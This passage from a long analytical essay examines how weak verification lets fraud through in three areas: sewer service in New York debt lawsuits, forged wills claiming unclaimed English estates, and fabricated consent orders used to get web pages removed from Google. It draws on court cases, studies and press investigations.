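A later case against Lamb is similar. He swore in June 2023 that he had given a Bronx woman's papers to a roommate with the same surname, and the woman says no such person exists. Her lawyer looked at 39 of Lamb's other cases from around that time. In every one, Lamb had reported giving the papers to somebody other than the defendant. If a server finds the defendant at home even one time in ten, the chance of missing 39 in a row is under 2%, and at one time in four it is about 1 in 75,000. Lamb calls the claims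 bogus and says that people pretend not to have received papers they did not want. Some surely do, and a court should be wary of a debtor's denial. But the pattern in the 39 cases comes from Lamb's own affidavits, so it does not depend on the defendants' honesty.

Each of those affidavits looks normal by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares a process server's affidavits, but a clerk sees them one at a time, mixed in with those of other servers.

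The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that licenses servers, told Rock and Mellins that it has received fewer reports of sewer service since the rules took effect. Most of the consumer advocates they interviewed also saw some improvement, though others thought things had become worse because judges and regulators had relaxed. The number of reports is a weak measure because it also falls when false claims of service get harder to spot. The rules probably eliminated the crudest fraud, but how much of the rest survived is unknown.

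### How often anybody checks

A defendant who denies having received the papers can ask for a *traverse hearing*, where a judge examines whether the server delivered them properly and can dismiss the case if not. New York City's courts took in about 434,000 consumer credit cases from 2019 to 2024 and held 656 traverse hearings, about one for every 660 cases. Al Baker, the court system's spokesperson, called this number "not particularly informative" without knowing how many defendants had asked for a hearing and had good grounds. He is right that it does not measure how willing judges are to grant hearings, but it does measure how often servers had to defend their affidavits. The defendants with the best grounds are the least likely to ask for a hearing, because they do not know about the case.

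The city agency randomly audits process servers who work in the housing courts, but in consumer credit cases it investigates only after a complaint or a finding of improper service at a hearing. Between 2019 and the fall of 2024, it suspended or refused to renew licenses 242 times across all kinds of court work, 47 of them because the server had failed the exam. Fines can reach $1,000 per violation. In Lamb's roughly 25 years as a server, the agency has suspended his license twice, judges have found improper service in several hearings, and his known fines total $2,125.

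Creditors say they have no reason to want bad service. Donald Maurice, a lawyer who represents creditors and a lobbying group for debt buyers, argues that it leaves a lender with a judgment it cannot enforce and exposes the lender to lawsuits and regulators. The argument works if defendants often challenge bad judgments. In Philadelphia, only about 1% of people with a default judgment petition the court to reopen it, according to Karbeling and Hemmons (2023), in *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases*, a report from Temple University's law school. Sykes shows that the risk Maurice describes is real, but the consequences came years later and all at once. Until then, a filer who never asked how the papers reached people would have faced almost no consequences.

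### The clerk's letter

New York then made the courts partly responsible for notifying defendants. Jonathan Lippman, the chief judge who had introduced the lawyers' affirmation in foreclosures, announced in 2014 that the courts would mail their own notice to debt defendants. He also required creditors to produce more evidence. Since 2022, section 306-d of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules has required the court clerk to mail a second notice in consumer credit cases. If that letter comes back as undeliverable, the court generally may not enter a default judgment.

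This makes sewer service less effective, because a server who goes to the right building but serves nobody gains little if a letter from the court arrives at the same address a few weeks later. The bar on default judgments also means that the court now needs some sign that the address works before it can rule against a defendant who hasn't responded.

The filer still supplies the address and the envelope. If the defendant moved out years ago and the new tenant throws the letter away, nothing comes back to the clerk and the judgment goes through. In 2016, one person complained to federal regulators that a creditor had won a judgment by sending papers to their foreclosed house while they were homeless. The complaint is unverified, and a letter to an empty house may or may not come back.

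| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPS record and photograph | The server was at the building at that time | Whether the server went in or gave anybody the papers |
| Name of the recipient in the affidavit | Nothing, unless somebody looks the person up | Whether the person exists and lives there |
| Clerk's letter | A notice went to the address the filer gave | Whether the defendant lives there, opens it and understands it |
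| Letter returned to the court | The address is bad | Bad addresses where somebody keeps the letter or throws it away |

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the 2022 law's effect. Comparing answer rates before and after it would be an obvious start, but the results would be hard to interpret because the courts' own mailings go back to the 2014 policy. A small change in 2022 could mean that letters do not work, or that the earlier mailings had already achieved most of the effect. Counting returned letters for each law firm and agency might be more useful. A filer with many more returns than the others has bad addresses, whatever the reason, and the clerks already receive the returned letters.

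### Why defendants do not answer

Rock and Mellins found through a public records request that defendants answered about 17% of the 366,000 consumer credit lawsuits filed in the city from 2019 to 2023, leaving some 304,000 unanswered. From 2019 to 2024 the courts issued roughly 152,000 default judgments against consumers, about 35% of the cases filed in those years, so many unanswered cases had not become default judgments. Some were presumably still pending, and creditors may have settled or dropped others. Some filers may also not have been able to meet the tighter requirements.

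People who work with these cases give very different reasons why defendants don't respond. Baker, for the court system, said that some consumers choose not to respond because the debt is valid and they have no defense. Perhaps more importantly, he said, many cannot afford a lawyer and don't know how to find one. Maurice says that people see no point in fighting over a debt they know they owe. Elena Rodriguez, a lawyer at the New Economy Project, which runs a legal hotline, says it is "super rare" for people to ignore a court document, because they fear the consequences. She sees the 17% as strong evidence of sewer service, which comes up on average at least once per hotline shift.

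Rodriguez hears from people who call a hotline, and someone who reads a summons and ignores it does not call. Her clients can therefore tell her very little about how often people ignore a summons. Maurice's clients see that no answer was filed, but cannot tell from that whether the defendant had given up or did not know about the case.

The courts' mailings are evidence that sewer service doesn't fully explain why 83% of defendants did not answer. If the mailings went out as announced, a letter from the court should have reached most defendants whose address was right, whatever the process server did. So a great many defendants either were listed at the wrong address or got a notice and still did nothing. Gordon's case falls under the same policy, and he says he knew nothing about it until 2024.

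Karbeling and Hemmons read the reasons defendants gave in all the petitions to reopen default judgments that the Philadelphia Municipal Court ruled on in 2022. They most often said that they had never received the papers or notice of the hearing. Others said they had gone to the wrong room because court staff sent them there, mixed up the date, or not understood that they had to come. The sample leaves out explanations like Maurice's, since "I owed it and saw no point in coming" is no reason to reopen a case. It also covers only the 1% who petitioned.

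Some of the Philadelphia petitioners who lost by default thought they had already settled, or said the debt collector had told them they didn't need to attend. A filer who gives defendants a reason to ignore the papers can prevent an objection even when the papers arrive, so GPS trackers and second letters don't help.

Cost may keep other people from responding. Public Citizen's *Raba and Jimenez’s important study* describes research on 2.2 million debt cases in 16 California counties between 2009 and 2020, 90% of which ended without the defendant taking part. California charges defendants at least $225 to file an answer, however small the debt, so a person sued for $600 might rationally not respond even with a decent defense. But such fees are unusual, and defendants usually don't respond in courts without them either, so the fee cannot be the main reason people stay silent.

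### Papers that people receive and cannot use

Some defendants don't respond because they got the papers but did not know what to do with them. Gordley, Stafford and colleagues (2023), in *Debt Collection Report*, tested this in Austin, Texas, for the advocacy group Texas Appleseed. They gave 30 people a mock court summons and complaint and as much time as they wanted. The participants understood some basics, such as that they were being sued over a debt, but were confused about how to file an answer and by when. 87% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so the average defendant probably finds the papers harder to understand. The ten who took part in Spanish had to read the summons in English, because the court does not provide it in any other language.

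The participants then received a plain-language letter with an answer form and instructions. Most understood the lawsuit better afterwards and could fill in the form, though the date of service still confused some. The study had no comparison group, and participants took the same survey twice, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the material twice. The participants also weren't actually being sued, and real defendants may have stronger feelings to overcome. *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, by Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica, suggests that news of a debt lawsuit brings on shame, guilt and anxiety, which could explain why so many people do nothing.

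### The Boston trial

A randomized trial in Boston comes closest to testing these explanations against each other. It was prompted by low turnout at a table of volunteer lawyers that a legal aid group had set up outside the debt courtrooms of the Boston Municipal Court. The lawyers outnumbered their clients three to one, according to *Drawn to Action* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine *The Practice*. This casts some doubt on the view that defendants stay away because they can't afford a lawyer, though people at home may not have known about the table.

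Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, randomly divided defendants in that court's debt cases into three groups. The control group got no mailing. A second group got a letter from the legal aid group, three copies of a tick-box answer form, envelopes addressed to the court and the creditor's lawyer, a map to the courthouse, and a sticky note for the calendar. The third got the same package with stamps on the return envelopes, plus a postcard the day before saying that help was coming. The letter used a cartoon figure called Blob and lines such as "You can do this!" because interviews had suggested that defendants were overwhelmed, misinformed or confused.

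Compared with no mailing, each mailing roughly doubled both the share of defendants who filed an answer and the share who came to the first hearing. These increases were statistically significant. The stamps and the postcard made no detectable difference.

Because the letters were assigned at random, the mailings must have caused the increase. This seriously undermines the idea that not responding is nearly always an informed choice. The letters contained no information about whether the debt was valid, so defendants who had already concluded that they owed the money had little reason to change their minds. One could object that the mailings were designed to persuade as well as inform, and may have led some people to contest debts they had meant to concede.

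The share of silent defendants who had a reason for silence that a letter could fix depends on how many respond without one. If only 5% of defendants take part without a letter, the bottom of the Federal Trade Commission's range, doubling that rate adds another 5%, or about one in 19 of the silent. If 17% take part, as in New York, doubling adds another 17%, or about one in five of the silent. Either way, most defendants stay silent. The share who would have liked to respond is higher, because some letters will have gone to bad addresses and some people will have opened them and still felt unable to act. The trial does not show how much higher.

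More responses also improve the accuracy of default judgments less than one might expect. In the earlier illustration, 4.7% of uncontested claims were bad when defendants contested 10% of the valid claims and 15% of the bad ones. If a letter doubles both rates, that share falls only to 4.4%, while the judge's contested cases rise from about 100 to about 200 per 1,000 claims. To make default judgments much more accurate, a letter has to have a stronger effect on people with a real defense than on everyone else, and counting answers and appearances cannot show whether it did.

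The trial also cannot separate the effects of sewer service and confusion. The package would have told defendants whose process servers had lied that they were being sued, and it would have given instructions to those who had received the summons but could not understand it. Both groups would have answered more often. The next round of the research compared letters with cartoons, letters with text only and letters in several languages, which helps to decide how to write one. Telling the two groups apart would require randomly sending some defendants a letter that only announced the lawsuit and others the full package. If the announcement raised the answer rate nearly as much, most of the people it brought in had probably never heard of the case.

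## Estates: forged wills and missing heirs

The Boston letters could help only people who were there to open them. In an estate case, the owner is dead and cannot say what they wanted, and the heirs may not know they are related to the owner.

*Probate* is the official recognition of a will and of the person who will carry it out. In England and Wales, the probate registry issues a document called a *grant*. Its holder can close the dead person's bank accounts, sell the house, pay the debts and pass on what is left. If there is no will, the law fixes the order in which relatives inherit. Anyone who doubts a will can lodge a *caveat*, which stops the registry from issuing a grant until the two sides settle the matter or a judge decides it. Without a caveat, the applicant gets the grant once staff have checked that the papers are in order.

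English law has required will-makers to sign in front of two witnesses since 1837, and the American states adopted similar rules. But witnesses are a safeguard only if somebody asks them what they saw and believes the answer. *Inheritance Forgery* (Weisbord and Horton, 2020) describes a Rhode Island case from 1908 in which both supposed witnesses swore that they had never signed the will or known that it existed. The state's highest court accepted the will anyway, because it contained a clause stating that they had signed.

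Probate lawyers speak of a "worst evidence" problem because the best witness is dead by the time anyone questions the will. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the family to make up for the missing testimony. In 2008 the drafters of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, allowed a notary's approval in place of two witnesses. Lawrence Waggoner, one of the drafters, conceded that someone with fake identification might get a forged will notarized, but said the disappointed relatives would typically challenge it. This is reasonable when a forger cuts out a widow or a son, but it fails when the dead person had no close family, or had relatives who have never heard of them.

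### A public list of estates without heirs

When someone in England or Wales dies with no will and no known relatives, their property passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, Latin for vacant goods. The government's Bona Vacantia Division administers these estates and publishes a list of them so that relatives can come forward. According to BBC News' *Unclaimed estates list taken down after BBC probe*, the list held about 6,000 estates in July 2025.

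The list is a notice to people whom nobody can name, but it also shows forgers the estates where officials know of no one who would object. A forger needs only one document, because a will that turns up late overrides the claims of both the Crown and any relatives.

On July 5, 2025, the BBC reported evidence that a criminal gang was using forged wills to claim estates in the south of England. In several cases, a name appeared on the government's list of unclaimed estates, and shortly afterwards a stranger produced a will naming themselves as sole heir. The claimants seemed to be connected through company directorships, and all had names of Hungarian origin. Friends and neighbors of the dead told the BBC that they had reported their suspicions and that nobody had acted. After the BBC's investigation, banks suspended the accounts of dozens of companies linked to the suspects. These remained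 allegations, and the Ministry of Justice referred only to "alleged fraudulent activity".

The best-known case concerns Christine Harverson, who owned a house in Wimbledon, in southwest London. In late 2023, a company told two sisters that they had inherited from Harverson, their aunt, according to *Virtual vultures?*, an article by the lawyer Harrison in the newspaper City AM. Then a man unknown to Harverson's family, friends or neighbors came forward with a will. *Dead wrong*, by the law firm Howes Percival, adds that the will was dated 2016, when Harverson was already housebound. The registry accepted it, and the police declined to investigate.

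The company that found the sisters was one of the heir hunters, which trace missing relatives, usually for a share of the inheritance. Their account on the Association of British Investigators (ABI) website covers nearly a dozen suspect wills. Most were a page or two long, lacked the usual legal phrasing, and left everything to one or two young people with no known connection to the deceased. According to Mondaq's *Stealing from the dead*, the applicants appeared to declare estates worth less than the inheritance tax threshold. The registry generally issues grants for such estates quickly.

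Inheritance tax normally starts at £325,000, and few houses in London sell for less than that. Sale prices in England are public, so a clerk who compared the address with recent sales in the same street could have questioned many of these declarations without knowing anything about the will.

Fraser and Fraser (2025), a firm of heir hunters, estimated that the gangs had taken up to £2 million. Heir hunters lose their commission when a will appears, so they have an interest in finding forgeries, which is why they were the ones who looked.

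### How the pattern came to light

Heir hunters had been flagging suspect wills since 2024. According to *Grave Robbers; probate researchers' role underplayed in BBC podcast* in Today's Wills and Probate, Neil Fraser of Fraser and Fraser recognized the scale of the problem late that year, when he reviewed his firm's cases for an article. A colleague noticed similarities to the cases in a BBC radio series on the abuse of powers of attorney. In February and March 2025, Fraser's firm and a competitor, Anglia Research, sent the BBC evidence that included wills, grants and comparable court filings from Hungary.

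A one-page will leaving everything to a friend is unusual but legal, and a clerk who sees one has little reason to stop it. A dozen such wills, all from people with no known family and all in favor of young strangers, are much harder to explain. As with the New York process servers, the evidence appeared only when somebody compared the cases.

Before they went to the BBC, the firms had spent most of a year trying to interest the authorities. The Government Legal Department replied that it had no power to investigate, but would make inquiries and go to the police if satisfied there might be fraud. The probate registry told Peter Turvey of Anglia Research that it had trained its staff in strict protocols for detecting fraud. Fraser blames limited resources, fees that do not pay for detection, and the lack of a single responsible body. Once the registry has accepted a will, relatives who think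 it false must go to the High Court, and Turvey's firm was paying for one family to do so.

Probate moved largely online from 2017, and many of the critics blame that change. Bob Neill, a former chair of the House of Commons Justice Committee, told the BBC that an automated system needs checks and that this one has none. Fraser says local registrars used to inspect the original will, verify the applicant's identity and ask questions that often exposed a false story. Now, he says, an applicant can post photocopied identification from anywhere in the world and never meet anyone.

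This probably made fraud cheaper, especially for people working in bulk. A man in London had done almost the same thing in 2006, so Turvey isn't quite right to call it a new type of scam.

### The misspelled name

The High Court's judgment in *The Solicitor for the Affairs of HM Treasury v Doveton & Anor* (2008) gives a full account. Denise Janovtchik died in a Wimbledon care home in November 2005, leaving more than £900,000 in the bank. The home's manager had never known her to have a visitor. A doctor who did not usually treat her wrote her surname as "Janovtechnik" on the medical certificate. The manager pointed out the mistake when she registered the death, but the registrar declined to correct it. The Treasury Solicitor's office then put the misspelled name and the value of the estate on its public list.

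A few weeks later Nicholas Doveton, a former trainee in two solicitors' firms, applied for probate of a will dated 1977. It left everything to him, although he had been a baby at the time, and nothing to Janovtchik's husband. The two witnesses, both dead, were his great-aunt and great-uncle. The will gave her name as Janovtechnik. Nobody could find a document from her lifetime that used that name, apart from papers that Doveton produced, and the judge concluded that it was simply a mistake. A doctor had made that mistake in 2005, so the will was almost certainly written after that.

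In this case the Treasury Solicitor's office had objected by lodging a caveat, which an applicant can clear by serving a formal warning on the objector and waiting just over a week for a response. Doveton swore that he had posted the warning. The judge found that he had not, and considered it significant that he had drawn up the affidavit before the time for a response ran out. New York process servers had used the same trick on debtors. With a sworn statement of delivery and no reply, the registry issued the grant on July 28, 2006.

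Doveton had declared an estate of £274,000, just under the tax threshold. He began emptying the accounts 11 days after the grant and had moved at least £925,000 to Switzerland by the end of August. A building society that held one of the accounts alerted the Treasury Solicitor on August 20. The office sued within a month and obtained an order freezing the money, but did not get the grant revoked until November 2008, after a six-and-a-half-day trial.

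An interview might not have stopped Doveton. He applied when registrars still questioned applicants, and the judge described him as polite, well-spoken and articulate, but also found that he had a strong propensity to lie. Interviews work best on applicants who have not prepared. A registrar who has nothing to compare the answers with is largely judging manner, so a call to the care home would have been more useful.

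### What the government changed

The government took the list offline on July 7, 2025, two days after the BBC's report. Turvey called this a kneejerk reaction. Removing the list hid the estates from forgers, but also from legitimate heir hunters, who start from the list and are the people most likely to notice a false will. But in September Fraser and Fraser warned that criminals were using copycat websites that still held the data, and argued that the real weakness was in the checks on applications.

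The list returned in January 2026. In *Unclaimed Estates list reinstated following review* (2026), the Bona Vacantia Division announced that its review had found no evidence that the list had been the source of fraud. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2008 judgment, in which the judge believed the care home manager's evidence that Doveton had told her he had read of the death on the internet. The review may have covered only the recent cases, but the announcement does not describe what the reviewers examined.

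The division's conclusion about those recent cases is more defensible than it looks. The wills appeared soon after the names were listed, which suggests that the forgers used the list. But the heir hunters who found the cases also work from the list, so they would mostly have found frauds against listed estates even if the forgers had chosen their victims some other way. Settling the question would require looking for similar wills among people who were never on the list.

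Each entry now gives only a name, a date of death, an area and a reference number. Forgers can no longer tell from the list which estates are worth most, but they can still find out by other means. Doveton lawfully obtained the death certificate, old electoral rolls and the ownership record of Janovtchik's flat in a few weeks. Relatives also have less information to identify an estate by. A woman who knows only that her grandfather had a sister in Leeds may not recognize the sister's married name without a maiden name beside it. The announcement mentions no change to how the registry examines wills.

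### What American court files can reveal

Weisbord and Horton tested the belief, common among American scholars, that forgery of wills is rare. They collected more than forty court decisions from the previous two decades involving a serious claim that a will was forged. In most of the cases decided on the merits, the court found forgery. English lawyers have a different impression. The journal Trusts and Estates, in *Are these the "forgeries of jealousy"?*, called a 2025 judgment against a will a rare example of a successful forgery challenge.

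Neither impression gives a rate, because people bring cases only when they have enough evidence and enough money at stake, and many settle. Horton's study comes closer because it covers every matter on the probate docket of Alameda County, California, in 2009 and 2010, whether or not a judge wrote an opinion. Seven of the 74 will contests in those files, or about one in ten, involved a claim of forgery.

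Alameda County had about 1.5 million residents, and at California's death rate roughly 19,000 of them died in those two years. That is about one will contest for every 250 deaths and one forgery claim for every 2,700. These figures are rough, since many people die without a will and some of the cases on the docket began earlier, but disputes were clearly uncommon.

Forgery claims would be uncommon whether forgery was rare or just hard to notice. Suppose four of the seven claims were true. If families contest half of all forged wills, the county had eight forgeries in those two years. If they contest one in twenty, it had 80. The files would look the same either way. Weisbord and Horton acknowledge that their cases necessarily leave out forgeries nobody detected, and that they can't tell whether forgery has become more common.

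Some estates are settled without a court file. California, like most American states, has a simplified procedure for small estates. Once 40 days have passed since the death, an heir can collect a bank account by giving the bank a statement signed under penalty of perjury, and no court reviews the claim. Life insurance money also passes outside probate when the owner has named a beneficiary. Weisbord and Horton describe a Wisconsin case in which a man's sister admitted at trial that she had signed his name on the form that made her the beneficiary. His wife and daughter knew about the policy and objected. If someone has no family, or their family doesn't know about the policy, there is nobody to object.

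### Proving a forgery

Relatives who learn that a will was forged must still decide whether they can afford to fight it. After the singer Teddy Pendergrass died in 2010, his son produced a will that left everything to the son. The son, his mother-in-law and a notary all swore that Pendergrass had initialed it in a van outside the notary's office. Notes kept by Pendergrass's nurses showed that he had not left home that day. The family won, but its legal fees came to $850,000.

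In Kansas, the bookkeeper of businessman Earl Field produced a letter giving her half of his $20 million estate. A university foundation, which stood to receive most of the money under an earlier will, needed nine days of trial, thirty witnesses and more than three hundred exhibits to defeat her. The decisive evidence was two drafts found in a paper shredder near her desk. The appeal court held that she had not needed to prove the signatures genuine, because nothing on the face of the letter was suspicious. The trial judge had awarded her $1 million in legal fees for acting in good faith, but the appeal court reversed that award.

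An heir may have too little at stake to challenge a forged will alone. If four cousins stand to share a £400,000 house and a challenge costs £120,000, none of them would rationally pay for it alone, even if certain to win, because each share is worth only £100,000. Together, they would gain £280,000. Heir hunters help by acting for several relatives at once, as in the High Court case *Andrew Fraser v Abbey King Khawaja* (2023). Gerald Reading died in 2021, leaving four cousins. When their heir hunter applied to administer the estate, he learned that someone else had already used a will to get a grant. The defendant did not attend court, but the court still heard evidence, found that the will was forged and referred the case to the police. The registry had issued the grant without this kind of examination.

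According to Weisbord and Horton, challengers almost never win a forgery claim without a handwriting expert, and the only challenger who lost such a claim at trial in Alameda County had relied on her own testimony. Yet a 1989 review of the few available studies found that examiners correctly judged whether one person had written two samples only 36% of the time. The expert in Doveton's case could not rule out that Janovtchik had used a second signature, since some people do. She was much firmer about the witnesses, whose names on two different wills matched so exactly that tracing was the likely explanation. The judge considered her evidence about the witnesses almost enough by itself to show that the will was forged, and other facts, such as Doveton's implausible story about why he had bought a typewriter ribbon, left the judge with no real doubt.

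Somebody used a forged death certificate, marriage certificate and power of attorney to obtain a grant over June Ashimola's estate while she was alive. Nobody had checked whether she was dead. Mondaq's *Challenging a grant of probate* explains that the High Court revoked the grant in 2025 after hearing her testify. Other victims lack that evidence because they can't appear in court to show that they are alive.

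### What light checking is worth

The argument for trusting applicants is strong, because most estates involve no fraud, and most families need the money and have no quarrel with each other. Horton found that probate cases in Alameda County lasted 507 days on average. Some of that time goes to selling property and paying debts rather than checking wills, but every extra step adds to the wait.

Strict rules also defeat genuine wills. American courts have rejected wills because a witness left the room too early or the testator signed the wrong page. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a reviewer of Weisbord and Horton's article notes that most of the cases on signing wills in the reviewer's own textbook concern people whose clear wishes failed over such errors. If one will in a hundred fails on a technicality and one in a thousand is forged, rules that prevent every forgery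 but double the technical failures cause ten more failures for each forgery they prevent.

Slow probate can help thieves because it leaves houses empty. Weisbord and Horton found that people who forge property deeds prefer houses that belong to the dead. The offices that record deeds must generally accept any that look valid. In 2008, New York Daily News reporters showed how little this protects owners by recording a deed to the Empire State Building with a fake notary stamp. Any notice sent to an empty house is likely to reach the thief before the heirs.

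These are good reasons not to supervise every estate, and catching the 2025 frauds did not require it. England and Wales issue roughly a quarter of a million grants a year, so spending one more hour on each would take about 150 full-time staff. Comparing each new will with the list of unclaimed estates would take almost no time, and a person would need to review only the matches. Even if wills appeared for a tenth of the 6,000 listed estates in a single year and each took a full day to investigate, three people could do the work. They could telephone the witnesses, ask neighbors whether they had heard of the heir and look up the value of the house.

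The division can already lodge caveats, as it did against Doveton, but a caveat only gives the applicant an objection to answer. The registry would have to make its own inquiries and confirm with the division that any warning had arrived. Honest heirs of listed estates would wait longer, but that seems fair, because officials had found no will before theirs appeared.

Forgers would adapt, and those avoiding the list could look for estates in obituaries. Thieves can find suitable houses that way, according to a Manhattan grand jury that investigated deed theft in 2018. But the people forgers found in obituaries may well have family, and some of those families would object.

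## Court orders against invented defendants

In the mid-2010s, some American companies that clean up their customers' online reputations sued people who did not exist or who had agreed to play the defendant. They then filed a signed statement in which the defendant admitted everything. A forged will succeeds when the real heirs never hear of it, but these companies had no real opponent to keep uninformed.

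The plaintiffs in these cases wanted a ruling that would get a web page removed from Google. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects websites and search engines from most lawsuits over what other people post, so a dentist who thinks a review is false has to sue the reviewer. Winning may achieve little, because the reviewer may be anonymous, abroad or broke, and some sites, such as the complaints site RipOffReport, do not let people take down their own posts. Google does not want to judge such disputes, but if a court has found a page libelous, Google will often *deindex* it, which means dropping it from search results. The page stays online, but hardly anyone will come across it.

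Google may still remove a page if a court order gives its address and finds the content unlawful, though it accepts only valid orders with a judge's signature, according to its *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders*. Google's *Government requests to remove content* describes this as deference to the courts, which makes sense when a court has heard both sides. But a judge will usually sign an agreed order because both sides agree, without checking whether the review is false, and Google then acts on the signature without checking either.

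### Supplying a defendant

Matthew Chan, who lives in Georgia, posted a bad review of a dentist on Yelp and a few other sites. Several months later, Yelp emailed him that it was about to remove the review because a court had ruled against him. Nobody had sued him. The order was against a "Mathew Chan" of Baltimore, who had supposedly agreed that the review was defamatory. Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen, and Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, reported in *Dozens of suspicious court cases, with missing defendants* that no such person seemed to exist there. The dentist told the court that he had not filed the lawsuit. His lawyer accused a reputation company the dentist had hired, run by Richart Ruddie, of forging the dentist's signature.

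Another of Ruddie's customers was a debt relief company that wanted to hide criticism on a blog run by Steve Rhode of North Carolina. Rhode might well have fought a lawsuit, so nobody sued him. Instead, the company's chief executive, Bradley Smith, appeared as the plaintiff in a Rhode Island federal case against a "Deborah Garcia" over a comment on a blog post. Garcia's signed admission came with the complaint, the court entered judgment, and Google deindexed the whole page. Smith's lawyer later said somebody had forged Smith's signature, so it seems neither party took part in *Smith v. Garcia*.

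A new comment can also get around the time limit for suing over an article. In 2013 a California newspaper reported that a parent had put fake signatures on a school petition. Two and a half years later, when it was too late to sue over the article, a comment appeared beneath it under the name Robert Castle, accusing the parent of taking bribes. Within months "Robert Castle" was sued and agreed to an injunction that seemed aimed at the whole article. Volokh suspects that reputation companies planted some of these comments. A planted comment would give the filer a new statement to sue over and an author certain to confess.

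Texas accused a California company, Solvera Group, of using a real person as the defendant. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2017), Solvera charged $10,000 to $12,000 to deindex a page. The company allegedly paid a California blogger to add a comment to the page, then sent a Houston lawyer a ready-made lawsuit and said the culprit had already settled. The defendant swore to living in the Houston area and to having written everything the customer objected to. The filing included a waiver of service, which gives up the defendant's right to formal delivery of the papers, and an agreed judgment for the judge to sign. The plaintiff was an invented business with a name close to the customer's, and the customer knew nothing about the case. One real estate agent signed Solvera's contract in June 2016, and the lawsuit reached the court on July 14.

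### How many there were, and what gave them away

Chan's case led Levy and Volokh to look for others, and by October 2016 they had found about 25. The plaintiffs had supposedly written their own court filings, yet the filings shared snippets of legal wording. Every defendant had consented to the order, and some courts issued it in less than a week. Fifteen cases gave an address for the defendant, and a private investigator could not find any of those defendants there. Public records miss some people, but even if they missed half of all real defendants, the chance of missing all fifteen would be about 1 in 33,000.

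Volokh then turned to Lumen, a research database to which Google sends copies of the takedown demands it receives. He went through the American libel orders submitted to Google from 2012 to mid-October 2016 and published the results in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (Volokh, 2021). The introduction, which gives his counts, is reprinted in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

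| Kind of suspicious order | Count | What was wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged order | over 90 | No court had issued it | Looking up the case in the court's records |
| Invented defendant | over 30 | The person apparently did not exist | Looking for the person at the address given |
| False confession | over 30 | A real defendant had apparently not written the post | Asking the website who posted it |
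| Little or no attempt at service | about 60 | The author probably never heard of the case | Asking what the filer did to find the author |
| Order covering official documents or news articles | about 10 | The defendant could not have written them | Opening the page |

Volokh counts over 200 suspicious orders, alongside about 700 that looked legitimate. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* gives an earlier, slightly lower count out of 700 orders in total. Depending on which total is right, 22% to 29% of the orders were suspicious and 10% to 13% were outright forgeries. The true forgery share is a little lower, because the count includes a few documents from after October 2016. Volokh considers the evidence for false confessions and missing service less clear than for the forgeries, but he also could not tell how many of the 700 orders that looked legitimate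 involved frauds too subtle to catch. The figures cover only plaintiffs who took their orders to Google, so they don't give a rate for libel suits in general.

The forgers were often careless. One forged default judgment against a Florida reporter carried the number of a different case, and Google deindexed her article anyway. Lumen lists other signs of forgery, such as a judge's title that does not exist in that jurisdiction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libel takedown injunctions and fake notarizations* describes a defendant, supposedly living in Turkey, whose signature bore a Colorado notary's stamp with the number 20121234567, which Colorado's secretary of state uses as a sample to show notaries how to format their stamps.

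Google seems to catch most forged orders by comparing them with court records. This doesn't expose an order against an invented defendant, because the case is in the records and the judge's signature is real.

### Silence and false consent

According to Levy, Ruddie first hired a Florida law firm to sue unnamed authors and give them notice in a newspaper they were sure not to see, which produced a default judgment. He began forging signatures of consent only after Google declined to act on that judgment. Google had apparently treated a defendant's silence as weak evidence, so he supplied evidence that looked stronger.

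After sewer service, the court knows it has heard nothing from the defendant, and it can require better proof of delivery or send its own letter. With a false consent, the file contains a waiver in place of proof of delivery and a signature in place of an answer, which satisfies a rule requiring a response from the other side. New York bars default judgments when the court's letter comes back undelivered, but that ban does not apply here because nobody has defaulted.

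The person whose page is targeted is also harder to reach than a victim of sewer service, who is at least named in the case and finds out when the creditor collects. The author of a web page may not be named anywhere in the file and loses readers rather than money. Chan found out because Yelp told him. Public Citizen's *Fraudulent Lawsuit Linked to a Reputation Management Company Is Dismissed* (2017) notes that the publisher of Rhode's blog received no notice of the order against its pages.

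Faked consent also raises the share of bad cases among those approved more than suppressed notice does. Most honest debt claims go unanswered, so suppressing notice leaves bad claims only slightly more common among approved cases than at intake. Honest plaintiffs get a signed admission much less often than they get no answer, so a case with one is more likely to be fake, though a busy judge is likely to regard such cases as the safest on the docket. Suppose that 5% of libel suits over web pages are fake, that all the fakes come with a full admission, and that one honest plaintiff in ten obtains one. Out of 1,000 suits, 95 honest and 50 fake ones arrive with an admission, so about a third of the agreed orders are fake. If half of the honest plaintiffs obtained one, the share would still be 9.5%, nearly twice the rate at intake. In general, if a share *a* of honest plaintiffs gets an admission,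 having one multiplies the odds that a case is fake by 1/*a*.

Genuine consent from the wrong person can also mislead a court. In 2016 an Arizona woman sued forty unnamed defendants over coverage of her arrest three years earlier. Her boyfriend at the time, whose statements to the police had fed the stories, signed an admission that substantially all of it was false. The order covered 98 web addresses and nine videos, including stories by national broadcasters. Nobody notified the broadcasters, although anyone could have looked up their contact details. At a short telephone hearing the boyfriend said "she did these things" but deserved a fresh start, and the judge signed the order. Levy, who described the case after asking the court to cancel the order on behalf of one of the affected websites, at first suspected a forged signature. He concluded that the boyfriend had signed willingly, though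 perhaps without understanding what he was admitting, so an identity check would not have exposed the problem.

### Lawsuits, prosecutions and new tactics

The publisher of Rhode's blog joined *Smith v. Garcia* to expose the fraud, with Levy as its lawyer. The judge called on federal prosecutors to investigate and dismissed the case in early 2017. The US District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Sanctions Order*, issued that April, required Ruddie to get three similar orders lifted in Maryland and Florida. He and some of his companies had admitted responsibility after the publisher sent subpoenas to him, his customers and two lawyers he had hired. He also agreed to pay $71,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Attempt to Vanish from Google Searches Materials*. That was about one year's fees under his $6,000-a-month contract with Smith's company.

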